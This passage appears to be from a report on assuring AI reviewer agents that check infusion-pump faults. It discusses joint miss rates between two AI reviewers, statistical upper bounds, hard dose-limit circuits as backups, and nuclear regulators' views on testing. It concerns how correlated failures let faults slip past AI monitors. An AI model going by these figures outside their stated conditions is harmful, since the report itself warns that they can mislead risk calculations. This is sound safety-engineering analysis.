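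The observed joint miss rate of 1.3% is based on only seven misses, and its 95% upper bound is about 2.3%. On the set of unfamiliar actions, the filter and the judges also failed together more often than independence predicts. A company that uses a simple check therefore has to measure the joint rate as well, unless it can make a strong argument that the check has no design mistakes.

That argument is most plausible when the check enforces a fixed limit. Suppose that 45 of the 60 faults that both reviewers missed would have made the pump exceed a maximum safe dose. A simple circuit could block any higher dose, and a model update would not affect it. If the circuit always works, it would prevent harm from those 45 faults, leaving 15. The upper bound would then fall to 0.12%, and the total gain over one agent would rise from 2.7 to almost 9.

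CNSC, ONR and the NRC similarly suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. But the circuit cannot detect a dose below the maximum that is still wrong for a particular patient. As Adelard points out, if a conventional system could always find the right answer, the company would probably use it instead of AI. A simple check deserves credit for enforcing its limit, but the AI reviewers are still the only protection against many other faults.

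### Whether this standard is too strict

A company could object that nobody asks human reviewers for this much evidence. Two engineers who trained together may overlook the same faults, yet few companies have measured how often. If regulators demand more from AI, companies may keep relying on tired or distracted people whose mistakes an imperfect agent would have caught. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that tests of isolated agents undervalue AI for this reason. People lose concentration over time, fail to notice the unexpected and become used to small violations, so an agent with different weaknesses can be a useful second check even if it is not very accurate.

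This is a good reason to use the agent, and the standard does not prevent it. A company can install a second reviewer because it expects some benefit, without stating how much. It needs a joint test only to claim a particular improvement, or to remove another safeguard because of it. In the pump example, the second agent caught 140 of the 200 faults the first missed, which may well justify its cost.

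Radpour's argument also depends on people and agents making different mistakes, which companies can measure in the same way. The samples would be smaller, since a person might manage to review 500 faults but not 20,000. If the person and the agent had no joint misses in 500 faults, the evidence would support a modest claim, an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of joint misses.

### Whether it is too lax

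The opposite objection is stronger, because the test includes only faults that somebody thought of and may miss the most dangerous ones. CNSC, ONR and the NRC write that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance of their safety. A precise figure such as 0.37% may give people more confidence than the test justifies, particularly after someone copies it into a risk calculation without its conditions.

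The objection is correct about high-hazard uses. The 0.37% figure is a test result for a stated population of faults, and nobody should treat it as the pfd of a reactor's safety system. Where a joint failure could kill many people, a regulator would be right to give the second agent no numerical credit and to require a separate means of protection.

The safety case then doesn't have to depend on the agents' reliability. Adelard describes three arguments a company could use: that the wider system can tolerate the AI's failures, that other components prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI reduces more serious risks than it creates. The pump's dose limit supports the second argument, even if both reviewers miss every fault.

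A joint test is still worth running in these cases because it can show that a claim is false. If a claim depends on there being only two joint misses, finding sixty is enough to reject it, even if the test is far too weak to show that the system is safe.
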